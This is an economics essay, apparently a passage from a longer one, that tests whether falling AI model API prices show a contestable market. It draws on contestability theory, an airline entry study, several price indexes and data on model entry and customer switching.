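# Do falling AI model prices show that the market is contestable?

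## What a contestable market is and what falling prices could show

A contestable market is one that firms can enter and leave without unrecoverable costs. The threat of entry then holds prices down even if there are only a few sellers, or just one. William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig set out the theory in a 1982 book, and large firms facing antitrust cases began using it in their defense. Stefanadis (1999) recounts in *Sunk Costs, Contestability, and the Latent Contract Market* that Microsoft, defending itself against the US government in the late 1990s, argued that its enormous share of PC operating systems gave it no power over price because it faced potential competition.

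The same argument now comes up about artificial intelligence. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, have become many times cheaper to use since 2023 at any given level of ability. In the second half of 2026, both companies cut their published prices repeatedly. Some observers conclude that entry, or the threat of it, limits what AI firms can charge. But prices also fall when a product gets cheaper to make, and when well-funded firms sell cheaply to win customers.

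### Tokens, training and serving

Software developers use a model through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another, and they pay by the token. A token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word. Providers publish a list price per million tokens for input (the text a customer sends) and a higher one for output (the text the model produces). Output costs more to produce because a model can process a whole prompt in parallel but generates the answer one token at a time, with another pass through the network for each token.

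Cached input has its own, lower price. Requests often open with the same text. A chatbot application, for example, resends its instructions and the conversation so far with every new message. The provider can store the intermediate results and reuse them, which takes up memory but skips most of the computation. Suppose a provider charges $5 per million tokens for input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output, and a customer sends 100,000 tokens to get 2,000 back. The request costs 55 cents with no caching, and 14.5 cents if 90,000 of the input tokens come from the cache. The bill drops by nearly three quarters without any change in list prices. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) points out that the cost of getting work done can also rise while the price of a token falls, because AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step jobs with little supervision, use far more tokens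 per task.

Serving cost is what a provider spends to produce the tokens it sells. The provider pays the training cost before it sells any of them, and that cost is the same whether the finished model answers one question or a billion. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, call this a classic case of economies of scale, since the average cost of a token falls as a firm sells more of them. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and such estimates usually leave out the trial runs. Spending on computing for the most advanced models had been roughly tripling every year.

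### Hit-and-run entry

Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, defines a contestable market as one where entry is absolutely free and exit is absolutely costless. Entry can be expensive and still count as free, provided that a newcomer can use the same technology as the incumbent, customers think its product is just as good, and it can judge whether entry would be profitable from the incumbent's current prices. Exit is costless if the newcomer can recover whatever it spent on entering, less ordinary wear. These conditions allow hit-and-run entry, in which a firm sees a chance to profit, undercuts the incumbent, earns money until the incumbent changes its price, and then leaves.

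No seller in a perfectly contestable market therefore earns more than a normal return in the long run. Waste cannot last either, because unnecessary costs attract new entrants just as excess profits do. Baumol called perfect contestability a benchmark and said real markets rarely, if ever, meet it.

Suppose a model costs $600 million to train and $4 per million tokens to serve. It stays useful for one year, and customers will buy 100 trillion tokens in that year as long as the price is no higher than $25 per million. A monopolist facing no threat of entry charges $25 and makes $1.5 billion after serving and training costs. Now suppose entry is free and exit is costless, so that a newcomer could somehow recover its training cost when it left, except for the share used up by its own sales. Any price that yields an economic profit will attract a newcomer, so the incumbent can prevent entry only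 by charging its average cost. That is $4 for serving plus $6 for training ($600 million spread over 100 million lots of a million tokens), or $10 per million tokens. At that price, the incumbent keeps 60% of its revenue after serving cost but makes no economic profit.

Bertrand competition leads to a lower price. In this case, two firms have already trained identical models, and each can supply the whole market. If both charge $10, either can take every customer by charging $9.99. The other then charges $9.98, and the cuts continue until the price reaches $4, the marginal cost of serving. Below that, each further sale loses money. At $4 neither firm recovers any of its $600 million, but that money is already spent, whatever price they charge.

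Baumol also concluded that price equals marginal cost when there are two or more sellers, but his argument relies on entrants. A newcomer facing a lone seller can sell more than that seller did only by pushing down the market price, so a price above marginal cost need not attract entry. A newcomer facing two sellers can take all of one firm's customers and a few of the other's, so it can profit from any gap between price and marginal cost. But firms charging marginal cost break even only where average cost has stopped falling, which never happens in the example. Two firms would spend $1.2 billion on training to supply what one could supply for $600 million. A perfectly contestable market would therefore settle on one seller at $10. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, likewise noted that a single producer would avoid duplicate training but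 would gain substantial market power. The actual AI market already departs from the textbook case because several firms train overlapping models.

### Sunk costs and quick replies

Marius Schwartz and Robert Reynolds objected in 1983 that even a small sunk cost (money a firm cannot recover if it leaves) could undo these results if incumbents change their prices quickly. The theory requires incumbents to react more slowly than new firms can enter and leave. *Baumol, Panzar, and Willig's Theory of Contestable Markets and Industry Structure* (Amavilah, 2012) reports that several economists criticized this assumption.

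In the earlier example of a monopolist charging $25, suppose a newcomer can recover 99% of its training cost on leaving, so that only $6 million is sunk. It enters at $24, takes the whole market and earns $20 per million tokens over serving cost, or about $5.5 million a day. If the incumbent needs a week to reprice, entry is profitable. If the incumbent responds within a day and the price falls to $4, the newcomer loses money. Potential entrants can foresee this, so they stay out and the price stays at $25. With the full $600 million sunk, the incumbent would have to keep its price at $25 for about 110 days before entry became profitable.

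Baumol, Panzar and Willig replied that entrants can sign up customers before they commit any money. In Stefanadis's formal version, contracts that last as long as the sunk investment protect the newcomer from a price war, so the incumbent must offer contracts at average cost or lose its customers. In the example, that means one-year contracts at $10. Shorter contracts give what the three economists called an "almost contestable" market. With six-month contracts, the newcomer has to recover its $600 million from 50 trillion tokens, which takes $12 per million on top of the $4 for serving, so the incumbent can charge up to $16. With three-month contracts, the newcomer needs $28, which is more than customers will pay, so the threat of entry doesn't limit the incumbent's price. Schwartz and Reynolds doubted that entrants in many industries could offer such contracts at all. Laboratory evidence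 gives the critics some support. *Market Contestability in the Presence of Sunk (Entry) Costs* (Coursey, Isaac and colleagues, 1984) reports that moderate sunk costs in experimental markets weakened support for the strong form of the theory.

For frontier models, those at or near the highest ability available, the timing is close to the worst case for contestability. A provider can change its API prices in a day, while a rival needs months and a very large sum to train a model that could take its customers. The rival cannot recover what it spends on electricity, salaries and failed experiments. It could resell its chips, but money committed to computing contracts that it cannot cancel would also be lost. API customers can generally pay as they go, so the reply about long contracts mostly does not apply. Entry is much easier for a firm that rents computers and runs a model somebody else has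 published, but running models is a different market from training them.

Korinek and Vipra nevertheless describe the frontier as contestable "for someone willing to spend the requisite amounts". Their example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose Grok-2 model reached the top three of a widely used ranking within 17 months of the firm's founding. They use the word more loosely than Baumol does. The example shows that a rich newcomer can enter the market, but spending 17 months and a fortune to do so is the kind of commitment that Baumol assumed entrants would not have to make.

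Their analysis of scale also gives reason to doubt that entry will stay possible. As the cost of a state-of-the-art model rises, a market of a given size can support fewer producers, so it tends towards natural monopoly unless it grows as fast as the cost. In their 2023 paper they expected very few leaders at the frontier and intense competition behind it. By November 2024 they counted 16 labs with models better than the original GPT-4, the OpenAI model that had led the field a year earlier, and they thought price competition among the leaders was close to Bertrand competition, with prices barely covering variable costs. They did not predict whether this would last, because it was unclear whether the investment needed or the expected profits would grow faster. They saw a risk that AI would follow many digital platform markets, where the hope of monopoly profits drew in firms that lost money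 for years, until only one or a few remained to earn those profits. The OECD brief adds that firms which own cloud services and applications as well as models can bundle them and make switching harder, which may weaken contestability even while model prices fall.

Customers can sometimes create the threat of competition themselves. Stefanadis describes American companies that depended on a single railroad and built track to connect to a competitor's line. One utility, Houston Lighting & Power, paid $24 million for ten miles. Once the railroads realised that such projects were feasible, they offered lower rates and better service to prevent them. Small shippers, which could not afford to build track, did less well.

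### The airline test

Stories like this one cannot show how much the threat of entry lowers prices in general. Potential entry is hard to observe, and in Baumol's theory even a long absence of entry may be a sign that incumbents behave well. Goolsbee and Syverson (2008), in *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, found a way to observe potential entry in US air travel.

Southwest Airlines, a low-fare carrier, was expanding from airport to airport. Suppose it already flew from Cleveland and then opened at Washington Dulles, without yet flying between the two. It could now easily add that route. The chance that Southwest would start flying a route in a given quarter was about 0.25% when it served one end and 18.5% when it served both. The threat of entry therefore rose sharply on a known date, before passengers could buy a Southwest flight on the route, so the effect of the threat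 can be measured separately from the effect of actual entry.

The study covers seven major carriers and 704 threatened routes between 1993 and 2004. It compares incumbents' fares with their level two to three years before Southwest began serving the second of a route's two airports. By the quarter when Southwest arrived there, fares were down 17%. Where Southwest then waited at least three quarters before flying the route, they were down 24%. After it began flying the route, they eventually fell more than 29% below the earlier level. More than half of the total drop came before Southwest flew the route.

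Lower operating costs at those airports could have produced the same pattern. Goolsbee and Syverson therefore controlled for the same carriers' fares from the same airports to places Southwest did not serve, and the estimated fall in fares only shrank from 17% to 15%. Fares to neighbouring airports in the same metropolitan areas did not change significantly.

It is less clear why the incumbents cut fares. On 223 other routes, Southwest had announced its flights in advance, so the incumbents had little hope of keeping it out, and fares did not fall significantly until it arrived. This suggests that the cuts on the threatened routes were meant to deter entry, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish a difference between the two groups of routes.

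These results are evidence that potential entry affects prices, but they are also evidence against perfect contestability. On a perfectly contestable route, fares would have equaled cost before Southwest became a likely entrant, and its actual entry would not have lowered them further. A comparable test for AI would need a dated event that made entry into one part of the market more likely, a record of prices there before the entrant sold anything, and a comparison with another part where serving costs changed in the same way but the threat of entry did not.

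### Reading a price cut

Without such a comparison, even a large fall in price is hard to interpret. Suppose a price drops from $10 to $2 per million tokens while serving cost drops from $4 to $0.80. The seller's margin over serving cost falls from $6 to $1.20 but stays at 60% of the price. A perfectly contestable market could produce these prices if usage grew fivefold, because training cost per million tokens would also fall from $6 to $1.20. A monopolist facing no threat of entry could produce them too, so the 80% fall is not evidence that potential entrants discipline the seller. If each 1% cut in price brings in about 1.67% more sales, the monopolist's most profitable price is always 2.5 times marginal cost, and it would go from $10 to $2 simply because serving got cheaper.

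A shrinking margin would be more informative, but it could still come from a firm that sells cheaply now in the hope of charging more later. US law permits much of this. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), a dispute over discounts on generic cigarettes, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff alleging predatory pricing must prove that the rival charged less than an appropriate measure of its own costs and was likely enough to recoup its losses through higher prices afterwards. The court left open which measure of cost to use. A price of $6 for the model that costs $4 to serve and $10 on average would be below cost only if the measure were average cost. Korinek and Vipra mention indications that some AI firms have sold below serving cost, and warn that this is hard to judge in a young industry with high fixed costs and uncertain demand.

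Recoupment is just as hard to prove while new firms keep entering, since a seller that raises its price after driving out one rival may attract another. In Baumol's perfectly contestable market, a seller cannot keep pricing below marginal cost, because an entrant could copy it, leave out the units sold at a loss and undercut it. Sustained sales below serving cost would therefore be evidence against perfect contestability, however low the price.

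The predictions below are tendencies, and several of the causes can operate at once.

| Explanation | Margin over serving cost | Timing of cuts | Later prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower serving cost | Can stay the same, as in the 60% example | After better chips, smaller models or more efficient software, with or without a rival's move | Stay low, because the cost stays low |
| Rivalry among present sellers | Narrows, towards zero if the products are close to identical | Soon after a competitor's launch or price cut | Stay low while the rivals remain; may rise if some leave or merge |
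| Potential entry | Narrows to what covers training cost, if the threat is strong | When entry becomes more likely, before the entrant sells anything, and only in the threatened part of the market | Stay low without any entry; rise if the threat recedes |
| Strategic pricing | Thin or negative | When a seller wants to win customers or weaken a rival, whether or not costs have moved | Rise once rivals have left or customers find it hard to switch |

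## How far prices have fallen and how much of the fall is lower cost

Few customers still use the models they used two years ago, so a measure of falling prices has to hold ability constant. Epoch AI, a research group, did this with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). It started from a score, such as the 33% that GPT-4 got on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. It went through models in order of release and kept each one that reached that score at a lower price than any earlier model had. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those prices over time, whose slope gives the yearly rate of decline.

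The method selects six models for GPT-4's score on the science questions. Prices are per million tokens, with input and output tokens weighted three to one.

| Release | Model | Price | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | $37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | $15.00 | 50% |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large (Mistral) | $6.00 | 36% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | $0.50 | 33% |
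| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | $0.13 | 39% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 (Microsoft) | $0.12 | 53% |

The fitted line falls 40-fold a year. It starts at $53, well above GPT-4's price, and ends at 8 cents, below Phi 4's price. Calculated from only the first and last actual prices, the fall is about 27-fold a year.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise for six benchmarks and a range of scores, and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The 900-fold rate is for GPT-4o's score on the same science questions and comes from four prices over seven months. The price fell about 62-fold in those months, from $7.50 to $0.12, and would fall roughly 900-fold if the trend lasted a full year. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest drops all began after January 2024 and might not persist, and its data end in March 2025.

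The price study did not model why prices fell. It listed smaller models and cheaper hardware as known causes, and it found no clear evidence that sellers had accepted lower margins. Epoch AI's review of 2025 described the falls as a sign of both "a more competitive market" and large efficiency gains, but the price study supports only the efficiency gains.

The 2025 figures also leave out reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, because their price per answer can be high even when their price per token is low. Newer work takes the number of tokens into account. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated that the cost of completing tasks had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, across models, reasoning settings and token budgets (Zhu 2026). In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu tried to measure the price per task separately and could not establish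 that it had fallen. But Zhu had token counts for only 14 of the 87 models that matter for Epoch AI's estimate, so this result does little to challenge the estimate.

### Slower rates for the market as a whole

The OECD index of quality-adjusted prices for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The index therefore roughly halved each year, which is far less than a 40-fold annual fall.

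Zhu's estimate is lower still. The list price of a given level of ability, measured on a scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores, fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Individual models got only 7% cheaper a year, and the average list price of the models on sale rose. Customers got more for their money because developers kept launching better models at about the old prices. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano first appeared in the data. When Zhu dropped six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the estimate fell to around 30% a year, and the 95% interval included zero under two of three statistical methods.

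Sellers can change prices in a day, but for most of this period they rarely did, which makes the price record harder to interpret. When a company halves the price of an existing model, its margin shrinks unless the model has become cheaper to serve. But if it launches a better model at the same price, the improvement may come entirely from its research.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates from 62 list prices between 2020 and 2026 that prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. Flagship prices showed no clear trend, and the trend line explained only 3% of their variation. However, Du defined flagships as models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens, so one that became much cheaper would drop out of the tier. The lack of a trend therefore doesn't show that the best models are sheltered from competition. The paper also sorts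 models inconsistently. It gives GPT-4, at $30, as an example of a flagship, but also uses it as the starting point of the mid-tier decline.

Much of the disagreement between these rates comes from what each one tracks. Suppose ten models reach a given score and an eleventh arrives at half the price of the cheapest. Epoch AI's measure, which tracks the cheapest model, halves at once, while an average over all eleven changes little. Rates also depend on whether they account for the number of tokens used. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied prices by the tokens each model used on a benchmark and found that the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They attribute the gap with Epoch AI's rates to counting tokens, a later starting date and a sample with almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

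| Measure | What it tracks | Period | Price falls each year by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Cheapest model that reaches a score, per token | 2023 to March 2025 | 9 to 900, median 50 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Cost of completing a task | Since 2023 | 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | April 2024 to October 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| OECD | Quality-adjusted index of language models | January 2024 to April 2026 | 2 |
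| Du | List prices by tier, with no adjustment for quality | 2020 to 2026 | 1.9 (economy), 1.6 (middle) |
| Zhu | List price of a given ability, across models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |

The rate of decline probably also depends on the period. Zhu also tracked the cheapest models, much as Epoch AI does, and found that the lowest price among models above the median ability of January 2025 fell only 37% a year. When the threshold was raised to the top quarter, the lowest price fell 57% a year. Some of the slowdown may come from the choice of threshold, but the fastest declines were mostly in 2023 and 2024, when prices were falling from what OpenAI had charged as the clear leader.

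### The break of May 2024

Du argues that in May 2024 competition replaced technology as the main force behind falling prices. The evidence is a Chow test, which compares a single trend line through all the prices with two lines, one before and one after a chosen date. The two lines fit significantly better (p = 0.005).

Du's evidence for a break in the price trend is weaker than it looks. Du tried every candidate date and reported the one with the strongest result, but the p-value is valid only if the date was chosen in advance. Only 16 of the prices come from before the break, against 44 after it. The test also pools models of every quality, so the release of many small, cheap models would change the trend even if nobody paid less for the same ability.

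Even if the break is real, lower costs may explain part of it. In the month of the break, OpenAI launched GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, compared with $30 for the original GPT-4, and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered with DeepSeek-V2 at $0.14. Both launches were competitive moves, but the new models may also have cost far less to serve. DeepSeek's later V3 model, for example, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. Du's own productivity index rose about fourfold during 2024, and Du attributes all of the rise to technical progress.

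That index also can't show how much of the fall in prices comes from lower cost, because it treats a model's price as the input and its quality as the output. If every seller had halved its margin, the index would have counted the lower prices as technological progress. The same problem affects Du's estimate that software and design account for essentially all of the fall in cost. Du subtracted the contribution of hardware and counted the rest as productivity, so the estimate also includes any change in margins.

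May 2024 also doesn't provide a test like the airline study's, because DeepSeek-V2's launch was actual entry, not just the threat of it, and Du has no comparison group of models that faced the same cost changes without the new competitor.

### What customers actually paid

List prices don't show what customers actually pay, because they leave out discounts, caching and customers' choice of model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) raises this problem with an earlier finding that the average price per token had stayed roughly constant, which was based on list prices weighted by usage.

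Two indexes that follow usage more closely fell steeply in 2026. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the data company Silicon Data's index, which weights token prices by volume, dropped below $1 per million tokens in October, down 54% from a peak of $2.07 in late May. The other index comes from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending and can see what American businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. It was down 48% from a late February peak of $1.22.

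Both are averages over what customers bought, so they can fall without any price cut. At the prices in the earlier caching example, $5 per million tokens for fresh input and $0.50 for cached, the average is $2.75 if half of a customer's input comes from the cache. If 90% does, the average is $0.95, 65% lower at the same list prices. YipitData's *What Can Nearly 2 Quadrillion Annualized Tokens Tell Us About LLM Pricing* (2026) lists caching among the main reasons for lower effective prices, and an executive at OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, told Phillips that longer jobs by AI agents were increasing the use of caching.

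The customer in that case may well be paying more. Sending 100,000 fresh tokens once costs 50 cents. If an agent sends the same 100,000 tokens ten times, the first request costs 50 cents and the other nine cost 5 cents each, for a total of 95 cents. The average price falls from $5 to $0.95 per million tokens, but the bill nearly doubles. Across Ramp's customers, token usage had risen for two months in a row by October while spending stayed flat.

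Customers can also pay less per token by switching to cheaper models. According to Ramp, businesses paid an average of $1.00 per million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026 and $0.40 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A business that used only Opus and moved half its tokens to Haiku would cut its average price by 30%. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in September, and that some companies had set cheaper models as the default.

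That shift alone looks too small to explain the drop. If frontier tokens cost $1.00 and the rest cost $0.40, reducing the frontier share from 53% to 45% lowers the average price by about 7%. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the price Ramp's customers paid fell 38% for OpenAI and 22% for Anthropic between August 1 and early September. Announced price cuts, caching and switching between models within each tier must account for most of the drop, but the published indexes do not separate them.

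The timing of the price changes is more informative. YipitData found that prices paid fell 39% in the second half of 2025, then only 6% from January to May 2026. Large companies buying through cloud providers saw no meaningful change in that period, and Zhu's list-price index was flat from January to July 2026. Steady progress in serving models would not on its own produce a long pause followed by a sharp fall. That pattern fits better with sellers deciding to lower prices, though efficient new models arriving in bunches could also produce it.

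### Taking out hardware and algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues made the most direct attempt to separate the effect of lower costs on prices from the effect of competition, using open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the parameters, so any firm with suitable computers can run them and sell access. When many firms sell access to the same model, the price should stay close to the cost of computing. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the trend in open-weight prices as a measure of technical progress that changes in profit margins barely affect.

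The main analysis covered only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year among all such models and 4.6-fold among the open-weight ones. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the figures were 11.7 and 4.7. Some of this fall came from better chips. The cost of a given amount of computing performance had been falling about 30% a year, which lowers prices by a factor of 1.4. Dividing the open-weight trends by 1.4 to remove that effect leaves an estimate of a little over 3 for progress in algorithms, meaning that a given score takes about a third as much computation each year. One way this happens is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. Epoch AI gives it as a leading example of how smaller models catch up with bigger ones.

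The fall in price on the science questions breaks down into a factor of 1.4 for hardware, 3.2 for algorithms and a remainder of about 1.2. For the mathematics problems, the remainder is about 2.5. On these figures, measured in logarithms, lower cost explains nearly all of the fall for the science questions and well over half for the mathematics problems.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the remainder is partly informative about competition. They suspect competitive pressure because prices suddenly dropped for closed models that score between 40% and 60% on the science questions, with no matching drop among open-weight models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may also have found ways to serve models more cheaply that open-weight hosts did not have. The remainder could even be noise, since the 90% intervals for the science questions largely overlap, at 2.4 to 11.5 for all models and 2.2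 to 9.6 for open-weight ones.

The estimate for algorithms could also be too high. If hosts' margins shrank as more of them entered, part of the open-weight trend is competition. The remainder also depends heavily on which models are included. Without the restriction to unbeaten models, prices on the science questions fell 3.8-fold a year overall but only 1.2-fold for open-weight models, which would leave a remainder of about 3. Even if the remainder consisted entirely of thinner margins, we could not tell from it whether rivals, potential entrants or a push for market share had caused them.

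### Dearer chips, cheaper tokens

Hardware costs changed direction in 2026. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that prices for renting GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, rose during the year while token prices fell. Cheaper computing time therefore can't explain why tokens got cheaper in 2026.

Phillips goes further and concludes that the industry's costs exceed what it can charge and that the gap is growing. The two price series cannot establish that, because one is per hour and the other is per token. Suppose a GPU rents for $3 an hour and produces a million tokens in that time. If the rent rises to $4 but better software doubles the output, the cost of a million tokens falls from $3 to $2.

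Output per chip has been rising. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore do about 1.8 times as much work. If rents had stayed constant, that would cut the cost of a token by about 43% in a year. The Ramp index fell 48% in eight months, even though rents rose. Efficiency gains of this size could explain a good part of the fall but probably not all of it. The remaining explanations are the shift to cached tokens and smaller models, and thinner margins.

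Current rents also overstate what some sellers pay. A company that bought its chips in 2024, or signed a long contract then, doesn't pay more when rents rise, although it forgoes more income by using the chips itself instead of renting them out.

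## What entry, switching and price gaps show

Price records alone don't show whether prices fell because margins shrank or because costs did. Evidence about entrants and customers helps, because rivals can reduce a seller's margin only if its customers are willing to leave. Narayanan and Kapur argued in *Up the Stack* (August 2026) that selling access to AI models has nearly all the features of a commodity business. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have similar costs and make models that perform alike, and customers can see this from hundreds of benchmarks. Each company can serve customers anywhere and change its prices freely, and competition from slightly weaker models makes collusion unlikely. Switching is easy because routing software can send the same request to any supplier. Under these conditions, Bertrand competition should push the price of a token towards the marginal cost of producing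 it.

Such thin margins could not pay for the industry's investments, which Narayanan and Kapur put at $4 trillion to $8 trillion by the early 2030s. Recovering that over five years at a 5% net margin would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year, the upper figure being about a quarter of world GDP. They therefore expect the labs to move "up the stack" from selling tokens to selling products that customers find hard to replace, such as coding tools and AI agents that act as "digital workers".

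This is a forecast of where the industry will settle once progress in training slows, so current data can't refute it. But the data can indicate whether models are already interchangeable and whether customers readily switch between them.

### Who entered

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenRouter, the routing service, publishes prices and token counts for nearly every model sold through an API. The Azure records cover individual firms' usage from July 2023 to June 2025, but only for the models Microsoft offered, mainly OpenAI's.

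The number of developers with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. The number of hosts, firms that run models and sell access to them, rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. Both counts are cumulative, so they include firms that have since left. They show that many firms could enter, but not that entry was profitable.

By December, 75 of the 85 developers offered open-weight models. Only ten, the same number as in April, sold closed models, which customers must get from the developer or its partners.

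The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. It also found that the number of developers offering the lowest price for some level of quality rose from two to eight over three years. A developer typically held that position for only a few months. A developer can qualify with a small, cheap model, so not all eight can match the best models.

### Whether customers move

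None of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had come out by February of that year. They handled about 30% of OpenRouter's tokens in September and about 60% in December. The ranking of the leading developers also changed. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, and Google's passed 40% around the middle. Both lost share after xAI launched Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model, in late August.

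However, a developer can lose market share without losing customers. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were barely affected. Grok Code Fast 1 did not cause an immediate drop in the use of rival models either. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* cites a later example from Fradkin and coauthors, in which Claude Opus 4.5 drew few of its users from Gemini. Newcomers seem to have won mostly new work. In a fast-growing market, that is easier than taking an incumbent's customers, which hit-and-run entry requires.

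Most firms also concentrate their usage on one model. Slightly more than half of Azure's customers used only one model in a given month, down from over three-quarters in mid-2023. Most of those that used several still put more than 90% of their usage on one, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as firms only experimenting with the others. This is weak evidence of lock-in, since a firm can rely on one supplier and still be ready to leave. Azure also did not offer Claude or Gemini at the time, so a firm that bought Claude elsewhere would look loyal to OpenAI.

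*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and one of its investors, Andreessen Horowitz, provides some evidence that certain users stay with a model. Most new users of a model soon stopped using it, but about 40% of those who took up Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using it in the fifth month. Aubakirova and colleagues think that the first model to solve a customer's problem becomes part of the customer's systems and is then hard to replace. These customers may instead have stayed because they had not found anything better.

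### Two measures of price sensitivity

Demirer and colleagues estimated that when one host of an open-weight model cut its price by 1% relative to other hosts of the same model, its token sales rose by about 1.11% relative to theirs. The 95% interval for this elasticity runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.5. If customers saw the hosts as interchangeable, the response would be much stronger, and a host that undercut the others by 1% would win nearly all of their business. The study compared hosts on the same day, after adjusting for each host's usual price and volume, so a surge in demand for the model itself doesn't affect the result.

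Some of those extra tokens come from other hosts, so if every host cut its price, total usage would grow by less than this. Total spending would probably fall in the short run.

An elasticity of 1.11 is very low for identical products. By the formula behind the earlier monopoly example, a seller facing it would maximise profit by charging about ten times marginal cost. Hosts probably couldn't sustain such markups with dozens of competitors. The elasticity is more likely low because customers take time to move and a host that cuts its price lacks the chips to serve everyone who would come. The estimate also partly reflects OpenRouter's software, which by default takes price into account when choosing a host.

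Aubakirova and colleagues report a much smaller number. In their data, a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage, and they conclude that demand is relatively insensitive to price. But this figure comes from fitting a line across different models, so it doesn't measure how many customers Anthropic would lose by raising Claude's price. The line is flat because customers heavily used both expensive and cheap models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 at about $1.94 per million tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash at about $0.15. Better models tend to cost more and attract more users, which makes usage look less sensitive to price than it is. Demirer and colleagues' results have the same problem, since their estimate is only 0.55 when they ignore differences between models and 1.08 when they adjust for them.

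Neither number measures the pricing power of a closed-model developer. Demirer and colleagues' estimate covers only open-weight models, because a closed model usually costs the same from every seller.

### Hosting as a nearly contestable market

Hosting open-weight models comes closer to Baumol's conditions than any other part of the industry. A newcomer can download the same parameters the incumbents use, run them with free software on rented chips, and find customers through a marketplace. If it fails, it can stop renting, and it loses what it spent on engineering and any rent it has committed to, but it never paid to train a model. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found 16 hosts selling DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5.

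Most open-weight models have few hosts. In late 2025, 137 had only one host and 14 had at least ten. Demand is also uneven. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that five model families received 87% of the requests in its sample of frequently used open-weight models.

Open-weight models with a single host could be used to test whether the threat of entry keeps prices down. Other hosts could quickly start selling these models, so in a contestable market the only host should charge little more than hosts charge for a similar model with many sellers. Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models with more hosts were somewhat cheaper, with a correlation of -0.23 between price and number of hosts. This suggests that actual competitors matter, much as airfares fell further once Southwest began flying a route. But the comparison doesn't adjust for model size, and hosts may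 prefer small models, which cost less to run.

The same model also sells at very different prices, which is another departure from the textbook case. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, sent identical test questions to competing hosts of six open-weight models and found prices that differed by up to 8.8 times. More expensive hosts were consistently faster but not more accurate. Choosing the cheapest reliable host that gave equally good answers typically halved the cost compared with the most expensive one.

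But some cheap hosts gave much worse answers. On one set of maths problems, accuracy for the same Llama model ranged from 40% to 75% depending on the host. A host can save money by, for example, storing the model's parameters at lower precision, and customers may not notice until they test the results. So sellers of a supposedly identical product compete partly on speed and on quality that is hard to see.

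### Serving costs inferred from hosts' prices

Closed developers rarely reveal what it costs to serve a model, but hosts' prices give some indication of it. MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025) uses the cheapest host's price as an estimate of marginal cost, for much the same reasons as Gundlach and colleagues. The lowest prices it reports are $0.03 per million tokens for models with 8 billion parameters, $0.20 for 70 billion and $0.90 for 405 billion. A line fitted to prices like these starts at $0.03 and rises by $0.02 for every ten billion parameters.

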